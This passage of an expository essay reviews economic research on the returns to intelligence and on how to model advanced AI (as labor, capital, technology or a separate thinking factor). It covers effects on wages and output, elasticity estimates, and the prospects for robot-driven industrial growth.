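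This problem affects publication and citation counts less than prizes, and those counts also rise with Olympiad scores, so the case against a plateau in science doesn't depend on prizes alone. However, a fifty-fold difference in the chance of winning a medal does not imply a fifty-fold difference in the mathematics produced.

### Scientists and their buildings

Agarwal and Gaule also found that participants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer mathematical publications than participants from high-income countries with the same Olympiad score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. By the estimates above, that is equivalent to scoring about 13 points lower out of 42. Likely reasons include worse universities and the need to earn money sooner. So even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, output seems to depend heavily on inputs other than ability.

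Nazi Germany provides a natural experiment for the laboratory sciences. The regime dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Both the dismissals and the bombing hit some German and Austrian science departments much harder than others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to estimate how each kind of loss affected research.

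Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the damage persisted in the long run. Output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations when a department lost 10 percent of its facilities, and it later recovered. Losing star scientists was especially harmful, which fits the evidence that ability matters even near the top.

In more recent wars, the loss of people and the loss of buildings have seldom been so separate. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists produced about 10 percent fewer papers after the Russian invasion, but Ukraine lost people, buildings and foreign collaborators at the same time.

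The four-to-one ratio shows how much scientists and facilities mattered at the margin, but not how well one could replace the other. As a rough illustration, suppose that these were the only two inputs and that doubling both would have doubled output. Scientists would then have a share s of about 0.8 in the ceiling formula for the CES production function. Waldinger's results fit both a σ of 0.5, where unlimited scientific talent in the same buildings could have raised output at most fivefold, and a σ of 1, where there was no limit.

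The estimate also comes from a period when research needed less equipment. A modern particle physicist without an accelerator is worse off than a 1940s physicist with a damaged laboratory, so the ratio is probably lower today, at least in some fields. The estimate also includes the loss of the dismissed professors' teaching, contacts and ability to attract colleagues, as well as the loss of their thinking.

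### Are ideas getting harder to find?

For whole fields, the best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from an identity:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. Bloom and colleagues find this in many industries, products and firms. For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. They calculate that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on equipment also raises the figure.

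Marginal returns compare more thinking with less on the same problem at the same time, so the eighteen-fold fall in output per researcher doesn't measure them. Chip designers in the 2010s faced a different problem from designers in 1971. They had to fit far more into the same space, after others had already used the easier methods. The effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over roughly 20 doublings, so each took about 15 percent more effort than the last, on average.

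Charles Jones's model, in which N researchers count as N^λ, can separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of problems getting harder. If the pace of progress is N^λ divided by the difficulty of the problem, and the pace stayed constant while N rose 18-fold, difficulty rose by a factor of 18^λ.

| λ | Rise in difficulty since the early 1970s | Effect of doubling the number of researchers now |
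|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18-fold | Pace rises by 100 percent |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | Pace rises by 41 percent |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | Pace rises by 15 percent |
| 0 | None | Pace doesn't change |

All four rows fit the same history. In the first, progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, so without the eighteen-fold increase, a doubling that took two years would have taken 36. In the last row, problems have not become any harder and the extra researchers did not speed up progress at all. We can't tell from falling research productivity which row is right. We can tell even less about what smarter researchers would have added, because Bloom and colleagues count researchers but don't measure their ability.

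Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on how research output is measured. *Should-Read*, a short commentary from Equitable Growth, questions the use of a constant percentage growth rate as the benchmark. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors per chip about a million times, so the latest doubling added about half a million times as many as the first. Measured by transistors added per chip, output per researcher rose about 29,000-fold. Percentage growth is better for predicting living standards, because economists usually measure those in percentages too, but the choice of measure matters when describing the productivity of thought itself.

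### What carries over to AI

The human range is narrow. Someone who just makes the top 1 in 10,000 on a normally distributed test is only about 1.4 standard deviations above someone who just makes the top 1 in 100. Both have the same kind of brain, the same 24-hour day and a few decades to learn and work. SMPY and the Olympiad data make it unlikely that the returns to ability run out within this range, but they don't show what happens far above it. They also don't show the effect of speed, since nobody can make a mathematician think ten times faster.

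Much of the gain from AI could come from raising the typical quality of thinking, even if extra intelligence stops increasing people's output above some level. If that level were one standard deviation above average, about 84 percent of people would be below it. Able people are scarce and each can do only one job at a time, so others have to do most of the world's thinking. A company with one good AI system can use copies of it for every task it suits.

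The returns to quality should also be easier to measure in AI than in people. Able children choose different careers, and parents, schools and employers treat them differently, so studies of people can never hold everything else fixed. Researchers can give a weaker and a stronger AI system the same problem, tools and time, then repeat the trial until luck averages out. This works best for short tasks. A ten-year research program, where human ability seems to make the most difference, would be much harder to repeat.

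Waldinger's long-run result is the least likely to carry over to AI. German and Austrian universities could rebuild their laboratories, but they apparently could not replace the scientists they had lost. Scientists of that quality are rare and take decades to train. A company that loses a thousand copies of an AI system can start another thousand as soon as it has the computers to run them. AI that did the scientists' work could therefore be replaced by spending money, as the laboratories were.

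## Should advanced AI be modeled as labor, capital or technology?

An AI system can do a scientist's thinking, but a company can buy it the way it buys a laboratory. This makes AI hard to place in the production function that economists use most,

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labor, α is capital's share of income, and A is total factor productivity (TFP). AI could be modeled as part of K because it runs on equipment that firms pay for and wear out, as part of L because it does work that people used to do, or as part of A because it relies on methods that are easy to copy once someone has found them. Economists have tried all three approaches, and some have added a fourth input.

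### A tenfold increase

Suppose that capital earns one third of income, and that either capital, labor or total factor productivity (TFP) rises tenfold while the other two stay fixed. Output is multiplied by 10^(1/3), or 2.15, if capital rises, by 10^(2/3), or 4.64, if labor rises, and by 10 if TFP rises. Economists who agree that AI brings a tenfold increase can therefore disagree about output by almost a factor of five, depending on which of the three they think it increases.

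The predicted wages differ even more. With ten times the capital, wages rise 2.15-fold, and with ten times the TFP they rise tenfold. In the labor case, nine AI workers join each human one, and pay per worker falls to 46 percent of what it was. Human workers' share of all income falls from two thirds to a tenth of that, or about 7 percent, while the owners of the AI workers get 60 percent.

These results assume that investors don't react, but they would. When labor rises tenfold, machines and buildings become scarce relative to labor, and the return on capital rises 4.64-fold. Investors build more until the return is back to normal, which happens when capital has also grown tenfold. Output is then ten times its original level, and wages are back where they started.

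| What rises tenfold | Output at first | Wages at first | Output after capital adjusts | Wages after capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Labor | 4.64 | 0.46 | 10 | 1 |
| TFP | 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The first row ends at 1 because the extra capital lowers its own return to about a fifth of the normal level, so investors let it wear out. The extra capital would remain if AI had made machines permanently cheaper to build.

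Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the same adjustment in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In standard models, capital is in unlimited supply in the long run, so productivity gains go to wages, but in the first few years part of the gains goes to the owners of capital.

The example uses a σ of 1 between capital and labor. If σ is 0.5, ten times the capital immediately multiplies output by only 1.43, and ten times the labor by only 2.5. After capital adjusts, ten times the labor still multiplies output by 10. Whether the effect is modest or enormous therefore depends largely on how fast people can build the capital that AI workers need.

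### Machines that take over tasks

Most economists who study automation treat AI as capital. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later extended, divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are usually complements. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

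In such a model, AI can raise or lower capital's share of income. When it takes over a new task, the income workers earned from that task goes to the owners of machines. When it gets better at a task it already does, that task becomes cheaper and, with σ below 1, its share of income falls. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives conditions under which the two effects balance, so that capital's share stays well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly every task.

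Even a falling labor share doesn't have to mean that workers earn less. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, so total labor income hardly changes. But wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations end up 34 percent higher.

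Economists often contrast automation with augmentation, in which technology makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. Suppose AI takes over half the work of preparing a tax return and the price falls by half. If customers then buy three times as many returns, accountants have 50 percent more work than before. If customers buy the same number, the same AI leaves accountants with half as much work as before.

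### Is a better computer more capital or more labor?

Many models let technology improve capital and labor separately, writing output as F(BK, AL), where B is the productivity of capital and A is now the productivity of labor alone. Jones and Tonetti ask which of the two rises when computers improve. A better computer could be like having two old ones, which would raise B, or like giving its user more hours in the day, which would raise A. Much of the literature assumes that B rises, without a very clear reason.

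In a task model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do. It doesn't make people better at the tasks they still do, although their wages may rise because the two kinds of task are complements.

The overall B can still fall. Suppose that σ between tasks is 0.5, all tasks are equally important, and machines go from doing half of them to doing 60 percent. Spreading the same machines over more tasks lowers B by 31 percent, while A rises by 56 percent because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Even if every machine also became 20 percent more productive, B would fall by 17 percent.

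Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in the private business sector, B fell by 1 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, while A rose by 2.3 percent a year. Much of the benefit of better machines therefore shows up in the data as more productive labor, even though the two figures alone could suggest that technology improved workers and made machines worse. This is a good reason not to classify AI by whether A or B rises.

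### AI systems as extra workers

The economist Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, counts machines as part of the labor force. Total labor is H + U, where H is people and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers, M, are a separate input that makes labor more useful:

Y = A · (H + U)^α · K^β · M^γ.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for machine workers to pay for themselves, people have to compete with them, and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

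Hanson illustrates this with exponents of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. The population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 34.7 percent a year. Before machine workers arrive, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

Afterwards, computers also do the work of labor, so their exponent rises from 0.02 to 0.27 and population growth no longer matters:

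(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

The jump depends entirely on falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the second formula would give 4.3 percent again. Hanson also assumes that investors can build any number of machines instantly. If customers want people to perform some services, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output.

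Hanson's machine workers do the work of labor, but their numbers grow like capital because investors build more whenever it is profitable. In the tenfold example, by contrast, the extra workers simply appeared. The machines' capital-like growth matters at least as much as the work they do, because people can't increase their own numbers nearly as fast in response to high wages.

Dominic Coey's blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests a similar change to Jones and Tonetti's model. Each task could use people, ordinary capital or "digital labor", which would grow with investment in AI and shrink with depreciation. Coey thinks this could ease the main limit on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labor. But ordinary capital also grows through investment and can also replace people within a task. Calling some capital labor changes nothing unless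 digital labor can do tasks that other machines do badly, or gets cheaper faster. Those are claims about what AI can do, and a model with several kinds of capital could also include them.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reject the idea that AI is like a million new workers arriving in the economy. They doubt that very fast growth is near, and say it would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on what it automates. These conditions help explain how AI differs from new workers. A million new people could immediately take messy jobs, or jobs in which customers want to deal with a person. AI adds labor only where firms have managed to automate, and the economy may most need extra labor in the jobs they haven't automated.

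Moll and Imas also say that someone has to buy the output, that firms have to invest to produce it, and that AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of what the economy produces. Demand could fall short because AI's earnings go to its owners, whereas newcomers spend their wages. This is a serious concern for a few years, but less so over decades, because the owners can spend or invest the money.

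### AI as technology

Other economists model AI as an increase in A, the TFP term in the first formula. This fits the view of AI as a general-purpose technology, which improves most industries once firms have reorganized around it. Wages and the return on capital then rise in the same proportion, so income shares don't change, and the approach can't be used to study who gains from AI. It also treats AI as free, although data centers and electricity cost a great deal.

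AI resembles technology in some ways. A trained model is non-rival, meaning one firm's use of it doesn't use it up for others. But each firm needs chips to run it, and a chip that is busy with one firm's work can't do another's. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore treats such models as a distinct asset, non-rival but limited by computing capacity. Unlike a truck, which wears out as its owner drives it, an AI model can also become nearly worthless because a competitor has released a better one.

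Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, so any AI capital that statisticians overlook is counted as better technology. A rise in TFP after firms adopt AI is therefore weak evidence that AI belongs in the technology term.

In a variation on this approach, AI helps produce ideas, which then raise TFP. A single improvement in AI can raise output for many years because the ideas accumulate. But researchers' own tasks can still limit the production of ideas, so this version also needs a model of research.

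### A separate factor for thinking

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) argue in *Hardware and software* that economists draw the line between capital and labor in the wrong place. All production needs physical action and instructions for it. In their framework, hardware is anything that performs the action, whether it's a muscle or a machine, and software is anything that provides the instructions, whether it's a brain or a computer program. People and machines are substitutes within each group, while hardware and software are complements.

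Growiec and colleagues treat the usual model with capital and labor as a special case, in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. They argue that capital and labor have seemed to be complements because of this division of work, and will stop being complements if programs take over the thinking. They distinguish mechanization, in which machines replace muscles, from automation, in which programs replace thought. When machines replaced muscles, people could move to jobs that required thinking, but we can't infer from this what will happen when programs do the thinking too.

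Their US data for 1968 to 2019 show both processes under way, with software growing faster than hardware overall. To get these figures, they had to divide each worker's effort into physical and cognitive parts, which payroll data don't separate. Kording and Marinescu make a similar division between physical and intelligence sectors.

The division changes the tenfold example a lot. Suppose that half of labor's income pays for thinking, so that thinking, physical labor and capital each earn a third. If σ is 1, ten times as much thinking multiplies output by only 2.15, as would ten times as much capital. After capital adjusts, output is 3.16 times its original level instead of 10 times, because physical labor has not increased. Output would reach 10 times its original level only if robots were as good at physical work as AI is at thinking.

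Other models separate AI from traditional capital because the two affect different workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes cognitive labor, manual labor, traditional capital and AI capital. It assumes that more traditional capital raises cognitive wages relative to manual ones and that more AI lowers them. In the model, the government should at first subsidize AI and tax traditional capital, but should do the reverse once AI has lowered cognitive wages so much that cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs. A model with only one kind of capital couldn't produce this result.

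Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, treat "robots" as a separate type of capital because they replace workers more easily than other capital does. They also assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In most versions of their model, automation raises both growth and inequality.

### Wages and the cost of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes computing power the scarce input. Suppose that AI can do all work, given enough of it, and let c be the computing power needed to replace one worker. If there is only one kind of worker, L of them, and computing power Q is abundant enough for firms to use it in every task, output becomes

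Y = v · (Q + c · L),

where v is what one more unit of computing power produces. In this economy a person is worth exactly as much as the computing power that the person saves. If replacing an accountant takes 10 units and each unit could produce $3 an hour elsewhere, the accountant earns $30 an hour. Nobody would pay more, because the computers could do the job for $30.

The same limit applies to work that firms never automate. Restrepo expects that people may keep providing some services the economy could grow without, such as hospitality or live performance. These workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them.

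Labor's share of income is c · L ÷ (Q + c · L), which falls towards zero as computing power grows. That share may still be far from zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers, as of 2023, and 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains would supply about 80,000 times as much computing power as the computers, which would need to double their total about 16 times to match them. The comparison is crude, because an AI system may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

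Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages will be no lower than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Since a competitive economy employs people where they produce the most, the group must earn at least that much outside the zone.

This argument fails, as Restrepo acknowledges, if production needs other things in limited supply, such as land. Workers in the zone would then have to outbid AI companies for land. Such limits also help explain why wages keep falling in Hanson's model but settle at a positive level in Restrepo's. Doubling all inputs doubles output in Restrepo's model but raises it by only 71 percent in Hanson's example, as if some unlisted input were running short. How low wages could go therefore depends on whether AI can also expand the supply of energy, land and materials.

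Wages can reach the same final level gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate a task only when they have computing power to spare, and wages change gradually. If the limit is the quality of algorithms, wages can drop suddenly. People who do the last task AI can't do may earn a large premium because they are scarce, then lose it as soon as AI learns the task.

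### Which model to use, and what could test it

Task models suit questions about the next few years, when AI does only some tasks and its effects differ between occupations. Hanson's approach suits a world in which machines can do practically any job. Putting AI into TFP is reasonable for a rough estimate of total output if the running costs are small. To find the marginal returns to intelligence, we need to model thinking as a separate factor.

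Income shares and prices could help to show which description fits. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose watching the share of income that goes to AI capital and its rental price, the cost of using it for a given time. If AI capital and labor are the only inputs and σ between them is constant, then

ln(AI income ÷ labor income) = constant + (σ − 1) · ln(wage ÷ rental price).

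Suppose wages stay the same and the rental price halves. If σ is 0.5, AI's income falls by 29 percent relative to labor's. If σ is 1, the ratio doesn't change, and if σ is 2, it doubles. If AI systems are additional workers, σ is extremely high, and the wages of the people they compete with have to fall with the rental price. If AI is pure technology, no separate income goes to AI.

So far the data favor complements. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of income paid to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) construct a quality-adjusted price index for AI hardware, which fell 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. They estimate a σ of about 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of skilled labor and equipment. That is just below 1, so a small error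 could mean the true value is above it. The estimate also comes from a period when there was little AI capital. They value the stock at $15 billion in 2018 and $625 billion in 2024, still less than 5 percent of the value of structures.

Both measures that Bontadini and colleagues propose have problems. Most firms rent AI through the cloud, and national accounts often record the rent as the purchase of a service, like a cleaning contract, rather than as the use of capital. The income then appears in the accounts of software companies. A few companies make most of the investment in the largest AI models, so an estimate of σ for the whole economy may mainly reflect how those companies operate. Other firms need time to reorganize before they can use AI well, so the response to lower prices looks smaller than it will eventually be.

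Data on single occupations might avoid some of these problems. If AI can do a job to the same standard as a person, Restrepo's model implies that pay for that job can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to do it for long. Economists could compare wages with AI running costs for work such as translation or customer support, where both are easy to find.

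## What happens when intelligence grows and physical inputs do not?

Treating thinking as a separate factor lets us ask what happens when it grows and everything else stays the same. Kording and Marinescu designed their model to answer this. In the blog post *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely powerful. The player would still miss some balls, because arms can move only so fast.

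The model has two sectors. The physical sector combines workers with machinery and buildings to produce a physical output, P. The intelligence sector combines workers with AI capital to produce an intelligence output, I. AI capital means effective computing power, so a more efficient algorithm increases it, just as an extra chip does. A CES function combines P and I into the economy's total output. Workers move freely between the sectors and earn the same wage in both.

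Kording and Marinescu treat the physical inputs as fixed because AI grows so much faster. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The capital that American businesses use grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years.

### Tasks that need a body

Kording and Marinescu classify tasks by whether someone could do them remotely, whereas economists often sort jobs into cognitive and manual ones. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching all take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because an AI without a body can't do them, however intelligent it is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American school districts that taught online had significantly worse results, although the lessons could be just as good.

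The size of the physical sector depends on how we measure it. About 30 percent of American workers need to use their feet or legs on the job, 34 percent don't use a keyboard, and 44 percent have manual occupations. Kording and Marinescu use the 30 percent figure.

Many jobs also combine intellectual and physical work. A mechanic diagnoses a car before repairing it, and AI could make the diagnosis from a photograph and a recording of the engine. Growiec and colleagues would count the diagnosis as software and the repair as hardware. Kording and Marinescu put the whole job in the physical sector, whose productivity they hold constant, so their model leaves out AI that makes mechanics better at repairs.

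### Two ways for returns to fall

The marginal product of AI capital is a product of two terms:

extra output per unit of AI = extra output per unit of intelligence × extra intelligence per unit of AI.

Either term can shrink. The first falls towards zero because intelligence and physical output are complements, with a baseline σ of 0.6.

The second term depends on a parameter, θ. Once AI does every intelligence task, the intelligence sector's output is AI capital raised to the power θ. In the baseline θ is 0.94, so a thousand times as much AI capital produces about 660 times as much intelligence. If θ were 0.6, it would produce only 63 times as much. A low θ slows growth but can't stop it, so the ceiling comes entirely from the first term.

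The value of 0.94 comes from a study of professional services firms. Kording and Marinescu chose the industry because most of its work is intelligence work, but these firms depend mostly on people, and an AI data center may have quite different returns to scale.

### Wages rise, then fall

In the main simulation, AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks while AI capital and physical capital stay fixed. Within the intelligence sector, AI and people are good substitutes, with a σ of 2.2. Solving the model at its baseline values gives the following path, with output and wages both set to 1 at the start.

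| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 43% | 2.8 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 56% | 3.7 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 92% | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 |

At first, the extra intelligence makes physical work more valuable, and wages rise. Later, most of the gains from automation have already happened, but displaced workers keep moving into the physical sector, where they share the same amount of machinery.

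We shouldn't read much into the size of these numbers. Output nearly triples in the second row because the economy starts with nine units of AI capital for each unit of labor, all of it idle until automation begins. Kording and Marinescu also chose two of the model's weights to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. When they raise the weight on the physical sector from 0.2 to 0.35, wages never fall. The rise and fall is therefore a possibility to watch for, and Kording says it isn't a prediction.

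In a second set of simulations, AI capital grows and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in that time, and wages rise throughout and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold, and wages rise more slowly. Wages fall only when Kording and Marinescu combine the slower growth with a σ of 1.33 between the sectors, which makes intelligence a substitute for physical output. Even then, wages recover after full automation and have no ceiling.

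So at the baseline values, wages fall only if AI spreads to new tasks while the amount of AI stays the same. That could happen for a year or two if firms adopt AI faster than they can build data centers, but it fits badly with the premise that AI grows much faster than anything else.

Output can also grow a lot before it saturates. In the baseline, unlimited AI with the same people and machines would raise output to about 18 times its starting level. The ceiling formula gives a factor of about 8, because the physical sector starts with only a quarter of all income. The rest comes from workers moving into physical jobs, which more than doubles physical output.

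### Why wages depend on where people work

Automation can lower wages only if it pushes people into the physical sector. Suppose it raises total output but nobody changes sector. Physical workers then have the same machinery and the same number of colleagues as before, but more intelligence to complement their work. Their marginal product rises, and since everyone earns the same wage, all wages rise.

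In the baseline, the wage is proportional to (output ÷ share of workers in the physical sector)^(1/σ). Suppose output rises by 10 percent and the physical share starts at 30 percent. Wages rise by 17 percent if the share doesn't change, stay the same if it rises to 33 percent, and fall by about 13 percent if it rises to 36 percent.

This gives economists something to monitor. Kording and Marinescu cite a study which suggests that jobs such as preparing and serving food have recently been losing share, because firms that don't use AI are growing more slowly. If so, automation should still be raising wages. (Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a newspaper-style version of the argument, state the condition backwards. It is a fall in the share of intelligence jobs that should worry us, not a rise.)

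The condition applies to average wages in a model where all workers are alike and can change jobs freely. An accountant who loses a job can't become an electrician right away, so some people could lose a lot even while the average wage rises.

### How well do we know the elasticity?

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence output. They take their value of 0.6 from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), in which Oberfield and Raval estimated how easily American manufacturers substitute between capital and labor.

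Oberfield and Raval compared factories in places with different wages and found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory. For manufacturing as a whole, they put it at 0.5 to 0.7. The second figure is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers, so the sector uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version of their model,

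σ for the sector = (1 − χ) · σ within a factory + χ · ε,

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. If σ within a factory is 0.4, ε is 4 and χ is 0.05, σ for the sector is 0.58.

Customers could do the same with intelligence. If AI makes online courses very cheap, students may switch from classrooms to those courses even though neither kind of school has changed how it teaches. The σ for the whole economy could therefore be well above the σ for any one task.

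Most other estimates of σ for capital and labor are also below 1. Young (2013), in *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level*, used data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005 and found that the overall σ is probably below 0.62. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. But Oberfield and Raval list a few well-known estimates between 1.25 and 1.6.

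Small differences in σ greatly change the ceiling on output. If the physical sector starts with a quarter of income, the formula implies that output can rise at most 1.8-fold when σ is 0.3, 4-fold when it is 0.5, 8-fold when it is 0.6 and 25-fold when it is 0.7. Even if Oberfield and Raval's range applied exactly, the ceiling would be uncertain by a factor of six.

There are good reasons to doubt that it applies. Labor in these studies mixes thinking with physical work, and capital includes some sources of intelligence, such as computers that schedule deliveries. Young also finds a lower σ in manufacturing than in services, so a figure from factories may be too low for the whole economy. The estimates also rely on fairly small differences in wages and prices, and nobody has observed what producers do when one input becomes a thousand times cheaper.

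Kording and Marinescu also offer indirect evidence. Information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computers improved exponentially. In a 2024 survey, Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent when averaged over all workers, including nonusers. Both results could reflect either a ceiling on the gains from intelligence or slow adoption, and the survey dates from a time when AI could do much less than it can now. A better test would compare how demand shifts between remote and in-person versions of a service, such as medical advice, when one becomes cheaper.

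### More hands and more machines

The main objection to the ceiling is that physical inputs can grow. Some ways of increasing them help much more than others.

In the model, the easiest way to get more physical work is to employ the people whom AI has displaced from intelligence jobs. If the share of workers in the physical sector rises from 30 to 100 percent, physical output rises by only about 70 percent, because more than three times as many workers share the same equipment.

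After full automation, investors could raise the ceiling by about half by doubling physical capital, but even unlimited machinery would raise it less than fivefold. People become the bottleneck because σ between machines and people in the physical sector is also 0.6. Removing the ceiling would require machines that can replace people in physical work.

AI could also make physical workers more productive by telling them what to do. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect this to be the first phase of rapid industrial growth, before robots that can build more robots. A novice with a camera and an earpiece might do repairs that now take an experienced technician. If such guidance doubled the productivity of physical work, it would also double the ceiling on output. But the gain is limited, as it is for Kording's batter. Once workers make no mistakes and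 waste no time, better instructions can't help them.

### Do robots lack bodies or brains?

Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will replace physical workers soon, because robot prices fall more slowly than AI prices. They report that the average industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. Their source dates from 2021, so the figures for the last few years are forecasts.

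One reader of Kording's blog post replied that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back. In that case, progress in AI would also speed up robotics, and the two sectors would not grow at such different rates. Binder (2026) makes this argument at length in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder concludes that machines can already do skilled physical work if something competent controls them.

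Remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. Elsewhere, even a perfect machine would have been a bad investment while it still needed a human operator, so its limited use doesn't show that the hardware was poor. We can't tell from these examples how fast such machines could do ordinary work, but we could find out by timing skilled people at the same jobs, first with their own hands and then through a robot. If they took ten times as long through the robot, better AI alone would not make it a good replacement for a worker.

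Robot hardware is already cheap. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot, the G1, for about $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it worked as fast as a person, never broke down and cost nothing to run. At half the speed and half the hours, it would still pay for itself in about 24 weeks.

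Few robots do such work yet. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The higher estimate is almost four times the figure for a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claims over 40,000 and says leading manufacturers are putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Morgan Stanley had expected 50,000 from China in the whole year, according to *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026).

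If the world total is 50,000 in 2026 and quadruples every year, it will pass 10 million in 2030. That would still be few robots compared with more than 3 billion workers, and shipments don't measure how much useful work the robots do. But sustained growth at this rate would make it hard to keep treating physical labor as fixed.

### Factories that build factories

If machines could do all physical work, they could also make more machines. Today, building twice as many factories would help little because nobody would be available to work in them. Binder argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and why most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. With robot workers, nearly all output could go into further growth.

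To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Other tables show how much equipment each industry needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, from a technical series on the same approach, explains how to combine these with data on how quickly equipment wears out. The result is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method.

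By this calculation, a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, without any new technology. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

The first doubling would take longer because the automated sector starts out tiny. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* describes an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fraction f of GDP from outside. If its capital grows at a rate g on its own, and κ is the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output, it matches the output of the old economy after

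t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g · κ/f).

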